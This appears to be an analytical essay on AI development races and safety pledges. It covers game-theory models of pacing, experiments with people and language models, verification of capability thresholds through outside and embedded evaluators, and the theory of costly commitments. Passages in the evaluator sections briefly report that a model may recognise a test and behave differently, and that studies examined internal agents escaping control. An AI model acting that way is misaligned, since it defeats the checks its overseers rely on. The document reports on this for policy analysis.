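Two firms could also keep pacing if each agrees to do so as long as the other does, and to race forever once either stops. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh proved that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can keep both firms pacing if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much to them as racing together. The threat is credible without a bond because a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

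An unconditional pledge lacks this threat. The table applies the model's payoff formula to two firms that start level with each other and with safety, using the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9.

| What the firms do | Pledging firm | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Pledging firm paces whatever happens, rival races | 0.256 | 0.417 |
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |

A rival that is sure the other firm will always pace gets 0.417 by racing and 0.400 by pacing, so it races. The pledging firm would have done better without the pledge. If it had promised to pace only as long as its rival did, the rival would have gotten only 0.345 by racing, so it would have paced. The rival's gain from exploiting the unconditional pledge is small, and it depends on how the hazard changes as a firm gets further ahead of safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, the hazard keeps rising,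 and the rival would do about equally well by racing or pacing.

Both sides may want to cancel the permanent punishment in a grim trigger, a weakness Schelling also saw in bonds. After a small departure, both firms could gain by resuming pacing, and a firm that expects this has less to fear from departing. Fudenberg and Koh's main pacing equilibrium doesn't need permanent punishment. Whenever one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses how long to continue before waiting. Once they are level, both keep pace with safety.

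The firms also have to start pacing early enough. Models that are already above the safety level remain dangerous during a pause, and the firms lose growth while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other will wait for safety to catch up only if it is less than about 0.06 units behind them, a gap that takes about 0.12 units of time to close. If the gap is larger, they keep racing. A pledge to pace is therefore easier to keep if developers make it before their models exceed the safety level.

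All these figures are illustrative, not estimated from data, and the unit of time does not correspond to any number of months. Mutual restraint is possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they assume that each firm can see what its rival does and respond at once.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI developers usually have unreleased models in house. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys the model. Until deployment, the new capability is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

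If a firm secretly starts racing while its rival paces, it gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, which is the time the rival takes to react. The rival then races at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap. With a constant hazard of 0.9, secret racing is worth 0.345 if the lag is close to zero and approaches 0.417 as the lag grows. Pacing is worth 0.400, so secret racing becomes the better choice once the lag exceeds about 0.61. At that lag, a firm that races secretly gains a lead of about 0.30 and earns roughly 36 per cent more than it would if its rival had kept level.

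The lag matters most at intermediate levels of danger, between the two cutoffs, where pacing may break down if the lag exceeds some maximum. Below the lower cutoff, the firms will not keep pacing however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff they can keep pacing however long it is. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

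This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more information tends to raise the danger. In their model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so a team that learns how close its rivals are can use that information only to judge how much risk it must take to win. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also use the information to punish cheating, and expecting punishment discourages them from cheating.

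*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, which makes restraint harder. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms cannot monitor each other perfectly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give up first.

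### Three labs and a prize for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to making its models more capable, and keeps it fixed throughout the period. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger of each new model, but it also means spending longer with models that are already dangerous.

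A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize, Π. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning against that rival by exp(κ), where κ measures how much the prize depends on speed. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lead of one year multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

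Gan then calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the industry before a lab will accept it. Let *V* be the amount by which the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) would fall if all *N* labs took a month longer. Each lab contributes equally to the hazard, so a lab that delays alone reduces the total by only *V*/*N*.

The lab has two reasons not to delay. It values money less the later it comes, at a discount rate of *r* a month. It would also lose ground in the contest. From an even start, its chance of winning is 1/*N*, and a month's head start changes this by κ(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying by the prize and dividing by what the lab can expect to own, Π/*N* + *B*, gives κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + *NB*). The lab is willing to delay only if

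*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, or *V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side of the last inequality the racing hurdle. In the main case, *r* is 0.25 per cent a month and the prize is worth three times *B*, so π is one-half. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 35 per cent, which is worth 2.5 per cent of what it can expect to own. Adding the discount rate, *r*, brings this to 2.75 per cent. Since the lab counts only a third of the hazard it removes, it needs a hazard reduction three times that size, about 8.3 per cent for each month of delay.

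If a common rule slowed every lab equally, no lab would gain or lose ground, and the labs together would take the whole hazard into account. They would accept another month of delay whenever *V* was at least *r*, or 0.25 per cent. The threshold when labs race is 33 times as high.

In the model, racing labs put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the labs as a group would allow only 0.06 per cent, extend the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 6 per cent. The labs could still finish with so small a share because, under the model's assumption that computing power doubles every six months, they would end with almost 3,000 times as much as they had at the start.

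### When one lab slows and two do not

Gan then held one lab to a lower research share and let the other two choose their best response.

| Research share of the lab that slows | Research share of each rival | Catastrophe risk | Risk if all three labs slowed equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even when one lab almost stops, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, mostly because of the lab that slows. If its rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent, so the rivals' restraint accounts for only about four of the 18 percentage points. It also delays their arrival by about two months.

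The lab that slows finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to roughly 1 per cent. Under Gan's payoff formula, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's roughly doubles because the rivals face less danger and have one fewer competitor. If all three labs followed the common rule, each would get more than three times what it gets from the race. A voluntary agreement to follow the rule would still break down in this model, because each lab could gain by speeding up again while the others complied.

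Rivals may also respond to restraint by speeding up. When one lab slows, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and become more cautious. But with three or more labs, the race among the others becomes closer to an even contest between two, in which a small lead raises the chance of winning by more. This gives them a stronger reason to speed up.

Gan shows that when all labs start at the same speed and one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs the cutoff is 3, which is the value Gan assumed for Π/*B*, so a very small slowdown produces no response. If the prize were worth only twice *B*, the rivals would speed up. With four labs, they would slow down only if the prize were worth more than eight times *B*, and with five labs, more than 15 times.

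The percentages describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would use exactly 50 per cent of their computing power for research, which means the model cannot show that competition for the prize is this strong. When Gan lowered the risk of a full-speed race to 25 per cent, the common rule reduced it to about 4 per cent, and the racing hurdle fell to 1.7 per cent a month. No value of κ produces the assumed race if the risk is below about 12 per cent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates were not specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

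The effect of one lab slowing down also depends on how much each lab contributes to the hazard. Gan assumes that each of the three labs contributes a third, so one lab can remove almost a third of the hazard by itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the most capable lab, so a lab that falls behind no longer affects it. If the two remaining labs in Gan's model accounted for all of the hazard and still cut their research to 35 per cent, the risk would fall only from 75 to about 71 per cent.

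The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share for the whole period. They cannot watch one another and adjust, so the model cannot represent a pledge that lasts only as long as rivals keep to it. This kind of adjustment made lasting restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's figures are therefore better evidence about an unconditional pledge than about a conditional one.

Many safety thresholds require extra safeguards but do not directly limit speed. Gan modelled a similar rule that required every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power. The labs in the model responded by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the rule allowed. The risk fell to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when a common rule also limited speed. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers audits but not speed,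 to leave the race as fast as before.

Besides a common rule, complete openness slows the race in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would account for all the danger its research created. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave out some research, and publishing also helps foreign rivals, which the model omits.

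In a third model, firms themselves might welcome a binding limit under some conditions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. When the market is larger than a critical size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Commitment devices can then improve outcomes, but only in some of the environments studied.

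### Races between people and between language models

Nobody has tested these predictions on AI companies under controlled conditions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how ordinary people behave in a simple race. They paired participants online, and each participant played a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

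The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners and tied players could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covered 338.

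Participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60 per cent, but the data did not support this. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The scoring may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move was enough to win, and even in the highest-risk group that move carried only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

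The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice better. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This suggests that people often match a rival's restraint as well as its risk-taking. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had planned beforehand, the effect was weaker and just short of statistical significance.

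The evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the most detailed analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just chosen Safe, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also controlled for their first move. Unlike in the models, each player's risk-taking endangered only that player's own earnings, so nobody could make a rival safer by slowing down. Players also had no way to bind themselves in advance.

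In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, and recorded 60 sequences of play from each. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. The share was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

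The opponent's last move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it did people's, while the distance between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, GPT-5-nano instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent).

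Such results are a poor guide to how a company would react to a rival's pledge, partly because a language model can play the game without understanding it. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its comprehension of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. When they changed the story but kept the same rules, its share of Unsafe choices varied between zero and about a third.

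## Can outsiders tell when a threshold has been crossed?

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could hold back together only if each could see soon enough what the other was doing. In practice, a rival that wants to respond to a safety threshold has to know where the threshold is, whether a model has crossed it, and whether the developer then did what it had promised. A published policy reveals only where the threshold is. Test results mostly stay inside the company. Much of the response is also hidden, because outsiders can see that a company has not released a model but not that it has paused training or tightened security around the model's weights. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold. Outsiders learned of this, and of the partial pause that followed, because OpenAI chose to tell them.

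### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling thought some limits hold better because they are simpler. His example in *Arms and Influence* was poison gas. Germany, Britain and the United States all had it in the Second World War, and none of them used it on the battlefield against the others. He regarded this restraint as largely a tacit agreement. A rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and enemies could hardly have settled those questions in the middle of a war. They didn't need to negotiate a rule of "no gas", because each side could expect the other to think of it too.

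A limit of zero also makes a breach obvious, because the first gas shell breaks it. After that there is no natural place to stop, so each side has a strong reason not to begin. Under a quota, a side that went slightly over could blame a miscount, and its enemy would not know whether to retaliate. Even a limit of zero needs some interpretation. The United States used tear gas in Vietnam but denied that this was chemical warfare.

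AI capabilities have few natural breaks of this kind, and the obvious ones, at the ends of the scale, are of little use. Almost every useful model would cross a line at "no help", since even a search engine gives a would-be weapon maker some help. A line at "the model can do everything a human expert can" would be clearer, but a model might become dangerous well before reaching it. Developers therefore put their lines in between and describe them with words such as "significantly".

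Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two tests for its automated AI research threshold, one near full automation and one partway there. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. AI progress meets the second if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

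Nobody can observe the pace of AI progress directly, whereas soldiers know when someone has used gas against them. "Twice as fast" is therefore hard to verify, although it is a conspicuous number, and Schelling noticed that bargainers often settle on round figures for that reason. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace. Growth of 70-fold would be 1.93 times the normal pace and would fall short. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a precise measure of something they can only infer from benchmarks and estimates.

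Developers could set clearer thresholds by basing them on their own conduct. For example, anyone can check whether a company has followed the rule "No release until an outside group has published its tests." Anthropic's policy uses this type of threshold for its reports, which must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But conduct is only loosely related to danger, so such a rule may delay harmless models and miss a dangerous one.

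### How Anthropic's definitions have changed

Anthropic's 2023 threshold for models that could copy themselves was unusually exact, because it was a success rate on a list of tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get more testing, and staff would prepare stronger safeguards faster, but the safeguards would no longer follow automatically. The threshold was easy to check, but Anthropic explains in the policy's change log that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It also says there that it no longer thought this level of ability called for level 3 safeguards, which may well be right.

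In the same revision, Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that its best tests changed often, and that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too soon. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin. These changes probably improved the assessments, but they left outsiders with fewer numbers to check.

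The threshold for automated research has changed more often. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and revised it in April and July 2026, after rewriting the whole policy in February. The July revision addressed a case the earlier wording had left open, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but something else slows it enough that the overall pace does not rise. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the existing trend might just continue. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development more and more. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

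The revisions did more than loosen the definitions. They also replaced simple statements with more detailed ones, as Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic Risk Report*. More detail leaves a company less room to interpret a definition in its own favor, but it can also add things to measure. To apply the current definition, someone has to estimate the pace of progress, the pace before AI helped, and how much of the difference is due to AI.

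### Stronger safeguards in a case of doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4 and the weapons threshold. The model scored too well on quick tests for them to show that the risk was low. But high scores did not show that the risk was high either, since making a weapon takes much more than knowing the answers.

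The policy made this possible because any doubt counted in favour of the safeguards. Anthropic could also add filters and security and still sell the model. If the promised response had been a long pause, acting on the same doubt would have been much more expensive. Rivals learned little from the decision, because Anthropic's inability to rule out the danger was weaker evidence about their own models than a clear finding would have been.

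### A doubling that nobody could confirm

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

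METR also made its own estimate over 11 weeks from August to October, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. The main benchmark measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Brinsa report how much the result depended on the method.

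| How METR analysed the benchmark index | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 |

METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a time before late 2025, and using that period as the baseline could make the later increase look larger. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained pace. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up in October to AI, but this was a subjective estimate.

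Informed readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That same week, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it, based on METR's report and the policy's wording. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

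The answer also came late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival waiting for outside confirmation would have been 16 weeks behind, and the delay may grow. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also published in November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the relevant capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

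### Who measures, and what they can see

Developers do most of the measuring themselves. They can see everything, but they also have the most to lose from an unwelcome result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, and Anthropic notes that they could object if the public version misled readers. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received it.

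Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers models that have crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. But Anthropic itself decides whether its models have crossed the threshold. If it wrongly judged that they had not, it would not have to get the review most likely to correct the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review anyway, and Anthropic has invited several reviews that were not required.

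Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, describes the limits of such tests in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model may do harm inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by questioning a model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

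Outsiders learn more when they can read a developer's internal documents, but the developer sets the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. Even so, a series of favourable reviews is weaker evidence when the company can veto them, because readers cannot know whether it blocked an unfavourable one.

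Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have also tested some models before release under voluntary agreements. They can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which helps them judge whether a model's advice would work, but secrecy limits what they can publish. A voluntary agreement also gives them no right to inspect models that a company keeps for its own use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

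In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any pledge to slow down and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, the evaluators are there by invitation. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other developers, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

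Anthropic made the commitment unconditionally and acted on it within weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to leave out some sensitive findings.

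METR's study of research speed, which began in August, gives some idea of how much such redactions matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Evidence that would convince a rival may also help it, which makes it harder to slow a race by making it more visible. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know how far they depend on METR's judgement, though they cannot check it.

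OpenAI has matched the commitment only in part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Critics told NPR that this fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

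The terms for publication are more generous. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo has six staff and four months for the pilot. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December Apollo was already saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that outside researchers thought it might end without a definite finding.

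OpenAI's first assessments are also about alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. This may show whether some of the promised safeguards work, but it will not check whether a model has reached High or Critical capability.

Google and Meta have let in outsiders for a narrower purpose. Both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. Companies that signed the White House accord in September pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which could involve much less access than an employee has. Developers have some reason to be cautious about whom they let in. In August, according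 to its *Updates*, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

### Erosion by small steps

An AI developer could pass a threshold gradually, like the child in Schelling's example who gets into the water without ever taking a step large enough to punish. If each model is only slightly better than the last, no single release looks like the one that crossed the threshold.

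Whether a developer observes a doubling in the pace of progress depends partly on its baseline. Suppose the pace rises by 40 per cent a year. A developer that always used the previous year's pace as its baseline would measure a 1.4-fold increase each year and never observe a doubling. Measured against the starting pace, however, progress would be 1.96 times as fast after two years and 2.74 times as fast after three. Anthropic's definition uses the pace before AI contributed much as the baseline, so gradual increases still count towards a doubling. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, whether or not any one model is a large advance.

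A policy can also change in small steps. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard they had to meet. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main threat came from users getting round the filters. The argument is reasonable, but an outsider who had read only the earlier version would have overestimated how much security the safeguards had to provide.

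Some of the small changes have strengthened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of differences, so anyone can add up the changes. This makes gradual weakening easier to notice but does not prevent it.

### When a vague line might help

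One possible advantage of a vague line is that nobody can safely go right up to it. Suppose a regulator will intervene once progress reaches a certain speed, and a developer wants to go as fast as it can without triggering intervention. If the limit is known to be 2, the developer can go at 1.99. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.6 and 2, going at 1.9 carries a 75 per cent chance of intervention, and a cautious developer will stay close to 1.6. Schelling similarly suggested that a government whose commitments could not be exact might benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it did not have to, since its opponents would then be less tempted to exploit loopholes.

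Whether outsiders can tell that a threshold has been crossed depends on someone other than the developer deciding where the threshold is. A developer that interprets its own threshold knows how it will read the vague words, and it has good reason to read them in its own favor when a valuable model is at stake. Rivals know this, so a vague pledge gives them little to rely on. A developer or an evaluator can publish a clear threshold and still keep the test questions secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass or fail them on purpose.

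A vague threshold can also work if the policy says what to do when it is unclear whether the threshold has been crossed. The 2025 standard of "sufficiently far away" was imprecise, but Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4 met it, and applied the safeguards when it could not. Under the 2026 policy, however, the automated research threshold counts as crossed only if Anthropic determines that it has been. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling, though it need only find it plausible that AI was the cause. In August its central estimate was just under 2, and although it thought a higher figure plausible, it reported that the threshold had not been met.

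## What makes a published pledge costly to abandon?

A purely self-interested developer would keep a pledge when *pL* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that others see it break the pledge, *L* is the loss that follows if they do, and *G* is the gain from breaking it. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $100 million by carrying on when it had pledged to pause. To deter it, the loss would have to exceed $100 million if outsiders were certain to notice, $200 million if they had a 50% chance of noticing, and $1 billion if they had a 10% chance.

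A developer can also rewrite the pledge before acting against it. Everyone can see a published amendment, so *p* is close to 1, but *L* may be small because the developer has technically kept its word. A rival deciding how far to rely on a pledge therefore has to consider the least damaging way for the developer to abandon it, which may be to amend the pledge rather than breach it.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

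The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a public statement believable to another government. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will face only if they back down, as when a president makes a threat on television and voters would punish a retreat. They sink costs by spending at the start, for example by mobilising troops. The house buyer's $5,000 bet in Schelling's example ties the buyer's hands. A developer that spends heavily on security before it has a dangerous model sinks costs.

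Tying hands changes what leaders will want to do when they later have to decide whether to act. A sunk cost works only as evidence of how much a leader cares, because the money is gone whatever they do next, but a leader who cared little would probably not have spent it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, since they lose nothing if the threat works, but this also makes war more likely because they cannot easily retreat.

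In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek added two more methods. Instalment costs fall due over time, whatever the signaller does later. Reducible costs come at the start, but the signaller can recover some of them by following through. In Quek's experiments, all four methods made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when low. A secure data centre might be a reducible cost, because it is expensive to build but saves time if the developer later has to protect a dangerous model.

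### Do audiences punish a broken threat?

Fearon's 1994 theory of audience costs depends on voters punishing leaders who back down. Tomz (2007) tested whether they would in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He described an imaginary invasion to 1,127 American adults. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Others read that he had threatened to push the invader back by force and then sent no troops. In the first group, 33 per cent disapproved of the president's inaction, compared with 49 per cent in the second, so the empty threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and among people active in politics.

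Part of that penalty may have been for making the threat at all. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) found that some people disapproved of the belligerence of the threat and others of the inconsistency of backing down. Survey respondents also know exactly what the president promised and have little else to think about, so they probably notice the inconsistency more than they would in a real crisis.

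Historical studies have found much weaker effects. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) argues that leaders seldom make threats too clear to back out of, because they value their freedom to choose later, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier statement. *Audience Costs* (Trachtenberg, 2012) examines about a dozen crises between great powers and finds little evidence that audience costs decided the outcome.

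A defender of the theory could reply that leaders who fear punishment avoid threats they may have to withdraw, so historians should expect to find few punishments. That is a fair objection to counting punished leaders, but a weaker answer to Snyder and Borghard, because a leader who avoids clear threats has not committed himself to carrying one out.

In August 2012, President Obama publicly warned that the Syrian government would cross a red line if it moved or used large amounts of chemical weapons. He said this would change his calculations, but did not say what he would do. A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's estimate. Obama decided on air strikes, then asked Congress to authorise them, and neither house held a final vote. He instead accepted a Russian proposal under which Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons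 and gave up a declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes, but Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

American voters did not punish Obama for failing to strike, mainly because most of them had not wanted him to. Shortly before the planned strikes, the Pew Research Center found 48 per cent of Americans against them and 29 per cent in favour. Two weeks later, 67 per cent approved of his decision to hold off and try diplomacy. Critics said he had damaged American credibility abroad, which is much harder to measure. The threat may also have partly worked, since Syria would probably not have given up any weapons without the prospect of an attack.

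Audience costs are weakest when the audience wants the leader to break the commitment. This is a serious problem for a pledge to pause AI development, because many customers and investors would benefit if the developer carried on.

### Who would punish an AI developer?

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. One of their cases was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. They regarded this as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. They thought OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-4's dangers had less effect, partly because it got less attention in the rush that followed ChatGPT. The comparison carried unusual weight because Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and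 it later led to a dispute between her and Sam Altman.

Anthropic's decision to hold back a model in 2022 was good evidence of what its leaders cared about then, but it didn't oblige them to delay the next one. Few outsiders can have known about the model while Anthropic was holding it back, so rivals had little chance to respond. The same limits apply to the sacrifices Amodei described in November 2026, when he said Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. They make Anthropic's intentions more believable, but because they have already been made, they add no penalty for changing those intentions.

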